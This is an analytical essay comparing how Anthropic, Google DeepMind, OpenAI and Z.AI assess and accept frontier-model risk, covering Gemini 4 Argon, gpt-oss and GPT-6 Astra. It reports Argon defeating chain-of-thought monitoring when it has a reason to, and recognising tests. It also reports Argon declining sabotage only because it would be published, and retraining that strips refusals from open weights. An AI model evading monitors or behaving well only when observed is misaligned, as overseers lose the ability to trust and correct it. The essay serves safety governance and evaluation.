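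Outsiders have gained better access since the August report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that the evidence supports those conclusions, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

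### Candour without a fixed rule

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

The failure on the feedback platforms supports both views. Anthropic's fixed standard didn't prevent or expose the gap, and the company declared the standard met on the day the gap opened. Under the new policy, it published the failure in detail and corrected an earlier rating, which no scorecard or activation report had led a developer to do. But if Anthropic couldn't meet the standard, the old policy required it to bring in temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance or, if these couldn't reduce the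 risk enough, to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. Under version 3, Anthropic fixed the gap and changed the rating from "very low" to "low".

The law may not make up for the lost requirement either. Anthropic says it deals with California's Senate Bill 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents, so the legal duty to follow a published framework probably doesn't cover everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the separate framework weaker and says it has no binding rules on internal deployment.

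Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down, though no rule required it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering another update to the policy, to keep humans in control of model development.

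## Google DeepMind's residual risk assessment

Google DeepMind decides model by model whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its Frontier Safety Framework lists each step in that decision. Google published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026. That version was still the newest on its website in late July, and in October Google used the framework's thresholds to assess Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time. Google is clearer than OpenAI or Anthropic about which conditions apply to which activity, but it also gives itself several ways to accept a model that falls short of its own recommendations.

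### The steps to acceptance

Google first identifies which risks could become severe, and has settled on four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation (changing people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause large-scale harm), and a combined area of AI research and misalignment. In each area, it assesses a model's inherent risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether to accept it.

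To assess inherent risk, Google tests the model for dangerous abilities, using the supporting software and computing power that others are likely to combine with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, because a model might otherwise cross the level between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually involves new safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and its risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the threshold.

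In version 3.1, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

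If a model has reached none of these levels, Google accepts its risk without assessing safeguards. At a tracked level, Google must assess the residual risk, and at a critical level it must also write a safety case. Google would base the safety case on the same considerations as the rest of the assessment, but writing one lets reviewers check each step of the reasoning and see which step failed if something goes wrong after release.

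In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team likes the tracked levels because they make Google act before a risk becomes severe, but points out that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The two CBRN levels are otherwise almost identical, so whether Google has to write a safety case for a model that helps with weapons may depend on a distinction it hasn't defined.

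### Facts about the model and facts about the world

For misuse, Google lists five kinds of factor that its residual risk assessment could take into account.

| Factor | What it describes | What could change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| How well the safeguards work | The model and the service around it | A new jailbreak, or a better classifier |
| How likely misuse and failed safeguards are, and what would follow | Partly the model, partly its likely attackers | More skilled attackers, or new abilities in the model |
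| Scope of the deployment | Google's release plan | Access for more people |
| Abilities and safeguards of other public models | The world | A competitor's release |
| How often related incidents have happened, and how severe they were | The world | A wave of attempted misuse |

Google can measure the first factor by attacking its own product, and it controls the third, but it can only estimate the others. Google's rating could therefore improve because a competitor released a model carelessly, even if Google had not changed its own.

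The comparison with competitors also has a weakness, because Google's example compares models by the capability level they have reached, and a level is only a minimum. One model might barely reach a level while another far exceeds it and would give an attacker much more help. Google doesn't have to announce that a comparison influenced its decision, whereas OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its requirements because of a rival.

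Google reasons that safeguards don't have to be as strong if people have rarely tried to misuse models at a given capability level. That could work for cybercrime, where attacks are common enough to count. But the first model to reach a level has no record of past misuse, and attacks with biological weapons are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google calls its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little history to base them on.

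For AI research and misalignment, Google leaves out the comparison with other public models and considers its own model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The change makes sense because a rival's badly behaved model does not make Google's safer. At the tracked level for stealth, Google can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. Anthropic relied on a similar judgement in its August Risk Report. Both judgements are less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested.

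### When each condition applies

Google sets two conditions for accepting a model that has reached a threshold, and they apply to different activities. The deployment mitigations must have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level, and the security of the weights must be good enough.

| Threshold reached | Further development | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (CBRN, cyber, manipulation) | Security only | Security only | Security and deployment mitigations |
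| AI research and misalignment | Security only | Security, plus deployment mitigations if the use is high-risk | Security and deployment mitigations |

For misuse, Google writes that the deployment condition is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The security condition has no such exemption. So if a model in training could help someone make a weapon, Google needs adequate security to keep developing it, but doesn't need a classifier that blocks questions about weapons until the public can send it questions.

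However, employees can send it questions. Google says background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insider misuse for now. This is plausible for a small research team, but less so as more people inside a company use its models. Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms had 50,000 people on them, which shows how many people can have access to a model before the public does. Google defines internal deployment as use restricted to its own employees, so contractors working for outside vendors should count as external users, and the model they use should need deployment mitigations.

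Google is stricter about internal use when the threat comes from the model itself. It requires deployment mitigations for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. A misaligned model could do serious damage in either role even if no one outside Google had access to it.

The security condition may start later than the table suggests. It applies only once Google knows that a model has reached a threshold, and Google commits to a full capability assessment only before a new model's first external release. A model could therefore reach the threshold in training some time before Google confirms it. The alert thresholds reduce this risk, and Google says it applies some mitigations early where appropriate, but it doesn't set a fixed schedule for testing during training.

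### How secure the weights should be

Google takes its security scale from RAND, which defines five levels by the attacks a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers attacks by amateurs, level 2 by professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 by criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations.

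Before April 2026, Google recommended level 2 for models that had reached a critical level for misuse. It now recommends its own "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include a dedicated team for insider risk, background checks, ID verification, test attacks that imitate well-resourced groups, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. Anthropic had done the opposite a year earlier, when it changed its own security standard to stop covering its most dangerous insiders.

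| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Theft could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
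| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Research acceleration 1 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, though the weights are worth less without the systems around them |
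| Research automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Google's reason for the cyber level is the most open to dispute. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model but recommends a level that isn't designed to stop them. It expects defenders to adapt after a theft, partly by using AI to protect their systems. But defenders need time to find flaws and install fixes, while the thief could start attacking at once. When Google released Argon, it gave trusted defenders access before everyone else. A theft of the weights before the public release would remove much of that head start.

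For AI research, Google admits that RAND's scale wasn't designed for the problem and uses it because nothing better exists. It also adopts RAND's goals but not the specific controls RAND lists for each level. This is fair, because RAND warns against treating those controls as a complete standard. But as a result, even an outsider who knew exactly which controls Google had in place couldn't be sure whether they amounted to level 2+.

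### Three ways to set the recommendation aside

The levels in the table are recommendations, and Google can accept a model with weaker security in three ways.

One is to decide that the security already in place is adequate. Google doesn't specify a minimum for this or say what evidence it would need. The tracked levels have no recommended security level, so Google relies on this kind of judgement for them from the start.

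Google may also consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Google argues that its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. This argument is strong when several companies have equally dangerous models, but much weaker for the first company to reach a threshold, because its weights may be the only ones worth stealing. Matching others could also keep security low across the industry, with each company citing the rest to justify its own level. Because developers keep most of their security secret, Google would often have little information for the comparison.

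Finally, Google can decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI made such a release with its gpt-oss models. Open weights benefit outsiders, who can study the model and run it on their own machines. But a release can't be undone, so this decision should require stronger evidence than the other two, and Google doesn't set a higher standard for it.

### The procedure applied to Gemini 4 Argon

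Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers capability thresholds, safeguards against misuse and the risk of losing control of the model. In its executive summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for CBRN as it applies to biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

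The word "approaching" makes it hard to tell which rule applies. A model that has reached a critical level needs a residual risk assessment and a safety case before release, while a model that is only close to it needs a response plan. Google added new mitigations despite this uncertainty, but readers can't tell from the summary alone how strong a case it had to make.

Google protects Argon against misuse with several layers of safeguards. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three that work in real time. One analyses the request and the earlier conversation, another uses the model's internal components to detect dangerous requests that look harmless, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. In Google's internal tests, Argon blocked more CBRN requests than earlier models did. That result alone would be as weak a form of evidence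 as the refusal scores behind OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, but Google's report also separately assesses whether the safeguards cover the dangerous subjects and how well they resist jailbreaks, which it grades by severity.

Google also controlled the risk by limiting who could use Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first offered the model to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and planned a version without cyber guardrails for them and its own internal teams. About two weeks later, it released the model to developers and paying subscribers. As with Anthropic's Mythos, the case for the less guarded version depends on whom the company approves. Google added more defenders to the program when it released the model publicly, which weakens any argument that only a small group has the unguarded version.

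The framework has different rules for Google's own teams. Google doesn't have to assess deployment mitigations against misuse for internal use, so it could give employees a model without cyber guardrails and still follow the framework. But if Argon has reached the tracked level for stealth, Google has to assess the misalignment risk of high-risk internal uses and apply more safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. Google's examples of these uses include building security infrastructure, which is close to what its teams might do with Argon.

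The main safeguard Google suggests for this situation is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Google calls this one of its most effective techniques and avoids training the model directly against its monitors because that could teach the model to hide its intentions. Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The monitoring should therefore work better against harmful plans that require a lot of reasoning than against simple ones.

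Argon is also much better than its predecessors at recognizing when it is being tested, and Mowshowitz finds mixed evidence on whether this affects its behaviour. He quotes a passage in which Argon decides not to hijack a compiler, the software that turns code into a running program, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right decision, but the reason gives little assurance about what the model would do if it didn't expect its behaviour to be published.

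Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it with humans still involved. This would keep Argon below the threshold for which Google recommends level 3 security. Google allows itself to use its own rate of progress as evidence because it thinks no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This is probably the best evidence available, but Google holds nearly all of it.

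In late October, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Carbon succeeded in writing secure code more than twice as often as Argon in Google's internal tests. Google again started with a limited group of defenders. Under the framework, two models count as versions of the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If that is true of Carbon and Argon, better performance would require a new full assessment only if Google believed it could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Whether Google reassesses the risk therefore depends partly on how confident it was in its first assessment.

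### Internal judgement and proportionality

The most serious criticism of the framework is that Google makes all these judgements itself. The GovAI team member notes that the framework's governance section omits who makes which decisions, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't explain when that would be or what information they would get. The same author contrasts this with Anthropic, which has promised outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. The author suggests that Google publish similar reports on the overall level of risk.

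Google did more for Argon than the framework requires. Outside testers examined the model for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, and Google took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process. These steps make the assessment more credible. But Google could skip such testing for its next model without violating the framework, and it would be most tempted to if a release were urgent or the results were likely to be bad.

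Google defends its approach by arguing that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and that the science of risk assessment is too immature to remove subjective judgement. The case for this approach is good, given how unreliable the score behind OpenAI's fixed rule was. A developer that can consider everything it knows about a release may notice dangers that a fixed test would miss, and can avoid expensive safeguards that do little good.

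However, judging proportionality means weighing the expected harm against the cost of stronger safeguards, and Google publishes an estimate of neither. It mentions costs to innovation in four of its five security recommendations, and in three of them it treats those costs as a reason against a higher level. Google bears most of those costs itself, while a catastrophe would mainly harm other people. It therefore has a reason to overestimate the costs and underestimate the harm, even if everyone involved is sincere.

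Mowshowitz makes a similar point about "holistic" assessments at all three companies. He thinks they work where a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fail completely where leaders only want to look safe. He has found the companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but objects that none of them will commit to anything. He also found the Argon report hard to use as a check on Google's judgement, because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them and sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

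California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks may put some outside pressure on Google. The GovAI team member tentatively welcomes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't appear to have written a separate document for legal compliance. If it hasn't, the requirement would apply to this framework, although it would be easier to enforce against a missing assessment than against a generous interpretation of "adequate" security.

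## OpenAI's gpt-oss, a release without deployment controls

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. The larger one, called gpt-oss from here on, comes close to OpenAI's o4-mini on reasoning tests and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent had relied on monitors, human reviewers and account bans, none of which work on a copy running on someone else's machine. The company therefore had to argue that gpt-oss would be acceptably safe even after a hostile user had retrained it.

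### What is left once the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can switch it off. It can't see what people ask the model, so it can't investigate or ban anyone, and it can't check who users are.

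OpenAI also can't recall gpt-oss if it turns out to have a serious flaw. The company could publish a better model, but everyone who had the old one could keep using and sharing it. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. By contrast, when outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

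Only safeguards built into a model's weights can remain after the weights are released. OpenAI gave gpt-oss two such safeguards by training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering material about weapons, especially hazardous biology, out of its training data.

The refusals offer little protection against someone willing to retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own retraining brought the refusal rate close to zero while the model kept its general abilities.

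The filtering does not seem to have removed much biology ability either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss that it had used in full for o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues compared versions of the two models that did not refuse, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting the missing data back.

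### A test that assumes a hostile user

OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, whereas developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this attacker, using the company's best training methods. They made one version as capable as they could in biology, with access to a web browser, and another as capable as they could in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

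OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the retrained versions with human experts and with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

| Test | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Long answers about making a biological weapon | Appeared able to give information on all five stages, as did rival open models |
| Questions about failed virology experiments | Above the average human score of 40%, below o3 |
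| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above the 63% of a strong expert, below the 80% of the experts' combined answers |
| Repairing published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Repairing unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong expert's 36.4% |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Solved none, like every other model tested |

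In biology, gpt-oss had most of the knowledge that the tests covered but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. The rating depended heavily on that weakness. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one about repairing published procedures.

The comparison with o3 also provides limited reassurance. AI Lab Watch had questioned whether o3 belonged below High, and in separate tests by SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, according to Wallace and colleagues. In July, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. A model roughly as good as o3 was probably not far below the point at which OpenAI would have applied the same caution.

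The cybersecurity result is firmer. Extra training barely helped, since gpt-oss already complied with the hacking tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level task to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but would be less of an obstacle to someone searching public software for flaws on their own computer, where nobody else can see the failures.

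### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group significantly more dangerous in biology. The company gave this question about marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after releasing the model.

At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with one version of DeepSeek's R1 model. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. During the assessment, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It found that on most tests at least one other open model now scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do, a conclusion that the two new releases made easier to reach without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

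Wallace and colleagues report an exception on an important test: gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rivals at repairing unpublished laboratory procedures, both before and after retraining. It had stayed below High because it lacked this kind of practical skill. The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI hadn't retrained the rivals or given them the same tools. Still, the judgement that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance the frontier" is based on the average of several tests, and an attacker would care most about the skill that is hardest to get elsewhere.

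Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem with this reasoning. A series of open releases could reach High or even Critical in small steps, with each release looking only slightly riskier than the one before. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It trained the biology version on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, since this was the model's weakest area. It also added the test on unpublished procedures, which a model can't have seen during training, updated an old virology test, and reported refusals separately from failures.

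OpenAI turned down some suggestions that could have changed the result. One was to measure what an attacker could do by asking a stronger closed model first and using gpt-oss for whatever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that this experiment would show little, because most of its test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and closed models already answered nearly all of them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much the two models together would help someone with a real plan, who would also have to ask openly dangerous questions.

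The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025). The test results METR saw beforehand came from a retrained o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft from its published account, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

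METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that OpenAI tried hard to make gpt-oss dangerous, but not whether the results were well below the High threshold or only just below it.

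### A rating of the model alone

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after retraining. OpenAI used this finding to justify a release, although it is a pre-mitigation judgement. It describes what the model can do once its refusals have been removed, and the only safeguard it accounts for is the filtering of the training data. Because the model was below High, the framework did not require OpenAI to show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

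OpenAI would have struggled to show that. Its framework offers three claims about malicious users, and an open release undermines all of them, because retraining can remove refusals, nobody monitors usage, and OpenAI can't choose who uses the model. The clause on rivals' models would hardly have helped, since OpenAI must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's framework is more permissive and lets the company decide that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Under OpenAI's rules, the company can in practice release an open model only if the model is too weak to need safeguards.

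The finding also depends on how well the model was retrained. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated gpt-oss because their training data was small and incomplete, their software tools were simple, and they never put back the documents that the filter had removed. Anyone who improves on these methods can apply the improvement to the weights that OpenAI published in 2025. If better retraining showed that a model offered only through OpenAI's own service was riskier than rated, the company could raise the rating and then add safeguards or withdraw the model. It could also raise the rating of gpt-oss, but that would not reduce the risk, because it could not take either of those steps with weights it has already published.

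One capable group would be enough to make this happen, because it could publish its version of the model for people with no technical skill. The group might not mean any harm. METR notes that the assessment did not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then releases the result.

Attackers may now prefer newer, stronger open models to gpt-oss, which would limit the damage if the gpt-oss rating was wrong. That would hardly vindicate the original assessment, because the risk would have moved to other models that nobody can withdraw either.

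### Can a safeguard survive retraining?

If developers could build lasting safeguards into a model's weights, they could release more capable models openly. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make the retraining take a lot of resources.

Filtering the training data looks like the most promising approach, despite its weak effect in gpt-oss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models that received safeguards later. The best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject withstood only several hundred steps of retraining. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole field of science than when it targets a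 narrow topic or a habit such as refusing. This might partly explain the result for gpt-oss, where OpenAI removed only some of the biology data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to protein models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. For text models, the paper cites evidence that filtering can withstand up to 10,000 steps of retraining, or 305 million tokens, far more than other safeguards can. But models like gpt-oss are trained on trillions of tokens. If a similar figure applied to them, undoing the filter would take less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, which the attacker OpenAI imagined could easily manage.

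*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes even this durability. It re-examines a leading study of filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, and reproduces the apparent resistance with little effort in an unfiltered model by changing the model's parameterization, the way its numbers represent what it has learned. The resistance in the original study may therefore have come from something other than the missing knowledge, and the paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given, for example through web search. For now, developers have no good reason to rate an open model's risk much lower because of safeguards in its weights.

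### How Z.AI rates its open models

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, takes this uncertainty into account in the rules it wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously retrained versions, and its developer can then release it fully. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

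The developer places a model in a zone by judging what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, who might use them and in what settings, and weighing this against society's ability to withstand the harm. There is no formula, so the zones leave about as much room for judgement as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". But Tse and colleagues say that an open model should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should report residual risk with wider uncertainty. They also want developers to check regularly whether many small increases in risk have added up, the problem Wallace and colleagues had warned about.

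The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues give the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging lets a developer find problems while it can still withdraw the model, and it gives defenders a head start. But it stops reducing the risk once the weights are released, so by then a yellow model should meet the green standard unless its safeguards can survive retraining.

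Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This omission is questionable, because only whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can monitor its actions or limit its permissions. Meta, another developer of open models, covers loss of control in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and promised to release the weights of a more powerful one, Muse Spark 1.2.

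The framework also covers the case where a developer moves a model into the red zone after releasing its weights. Since the developer can't reverse the release, Tse and colleagues say the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host copies and the companies that build on them.

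## GPT-6 Astra, released at OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded in a single post that Astra had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had applied the stricter rules to ChatGPT agent without being sure that the model needed them, but this time it believed the model would be extremely dangerous without safeguards.

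### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A hardened system has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say in August which condition Astra might meet. OpenAI's September description of the model closely follows the first.

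The most persuasive evidence comes from two experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke out of its protections after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours, which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

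Scores on standard tests are less informative. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into attacks. But Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws.

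Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that mentions "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes complete attacks on one browser and one operating system, and doesn't explain how these count as "many" or whether Astra can exploit flaws of every severity. Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer copies of itself, which could explain some of the difference. Still, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short, but it chose the more cautious reading, which triggered stricter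 requirements and delayed its product.

### Which rules applied

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI most likely applied these rules or something close to them, because its 1 September post linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework and used the same two conditions for Critical. But OpenAI may have revised the framework since April 2025. In August, SiliconANGLE described it as a 29-page document, which is longer than the April 2025 text. The rewrite OpenAI announced on 18 August can't explain the extra pages, because the article appeared 11 days earlier.

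There is no clear sign that OpenAI has published the promised rewrite. On 18 November, it described several new requirements, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release, but it presented these as new processes rather than a new framework.

In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. This may have complied with the 2025 rule, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company could also argue that the rule didn't apply until 1 September, when it went from saying it "cannot rule out" Critical to saying that Astra had reached that level. By then it had the new safeguards.

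OpenAI judged Astra's release by the same standard it had used for ChatGPT agent, and concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation after reading an internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership made the decision. OpenAI says a Critical model needs stronger safeguards than a High one, and outsiders can see that it built stronger ones for Astra. But neither the September post nor the system card sets out a separate standard for Critical, such as a minimum detection rate or a list of attackers that security must stop, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards were strong enough by a rule written in advance.

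OpenAI's case for releasing Astra had to cover two routes to severe harm. A malicious user might get Astra to attack a hardened system, or Astra might attack one without being asked. For ChatGPT agent, the company had concentrated on malicious users.

### What a refusal rate of 91.5% means

OpenAI's best-known figure for the first route comes from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Sampling uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way for Astra and 5 for Sol, so the difference is not due to chance.

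Some of it is due to how OpenAI chose the prompts. According to OpenAI, other AI models wrote them with instructions to get past earlier GPT models, so the set contains many attacks that were likely to work on Sol. The biology prompts, made the same way, show how strong this effect can be. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk ones, while Astra refused 97.3%. Sol does far better than that in ordinary use, and prompts designed to get past Astra should succeed more often than these did.

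OpenAI also used some of the same attacking models to produce Astra's training data. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to handle those models' attacks, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. This was sensible, but the published 91.5% combines the two halves, so readers can't tell whether Astra did worse on the unfamiliar half, or by how much.

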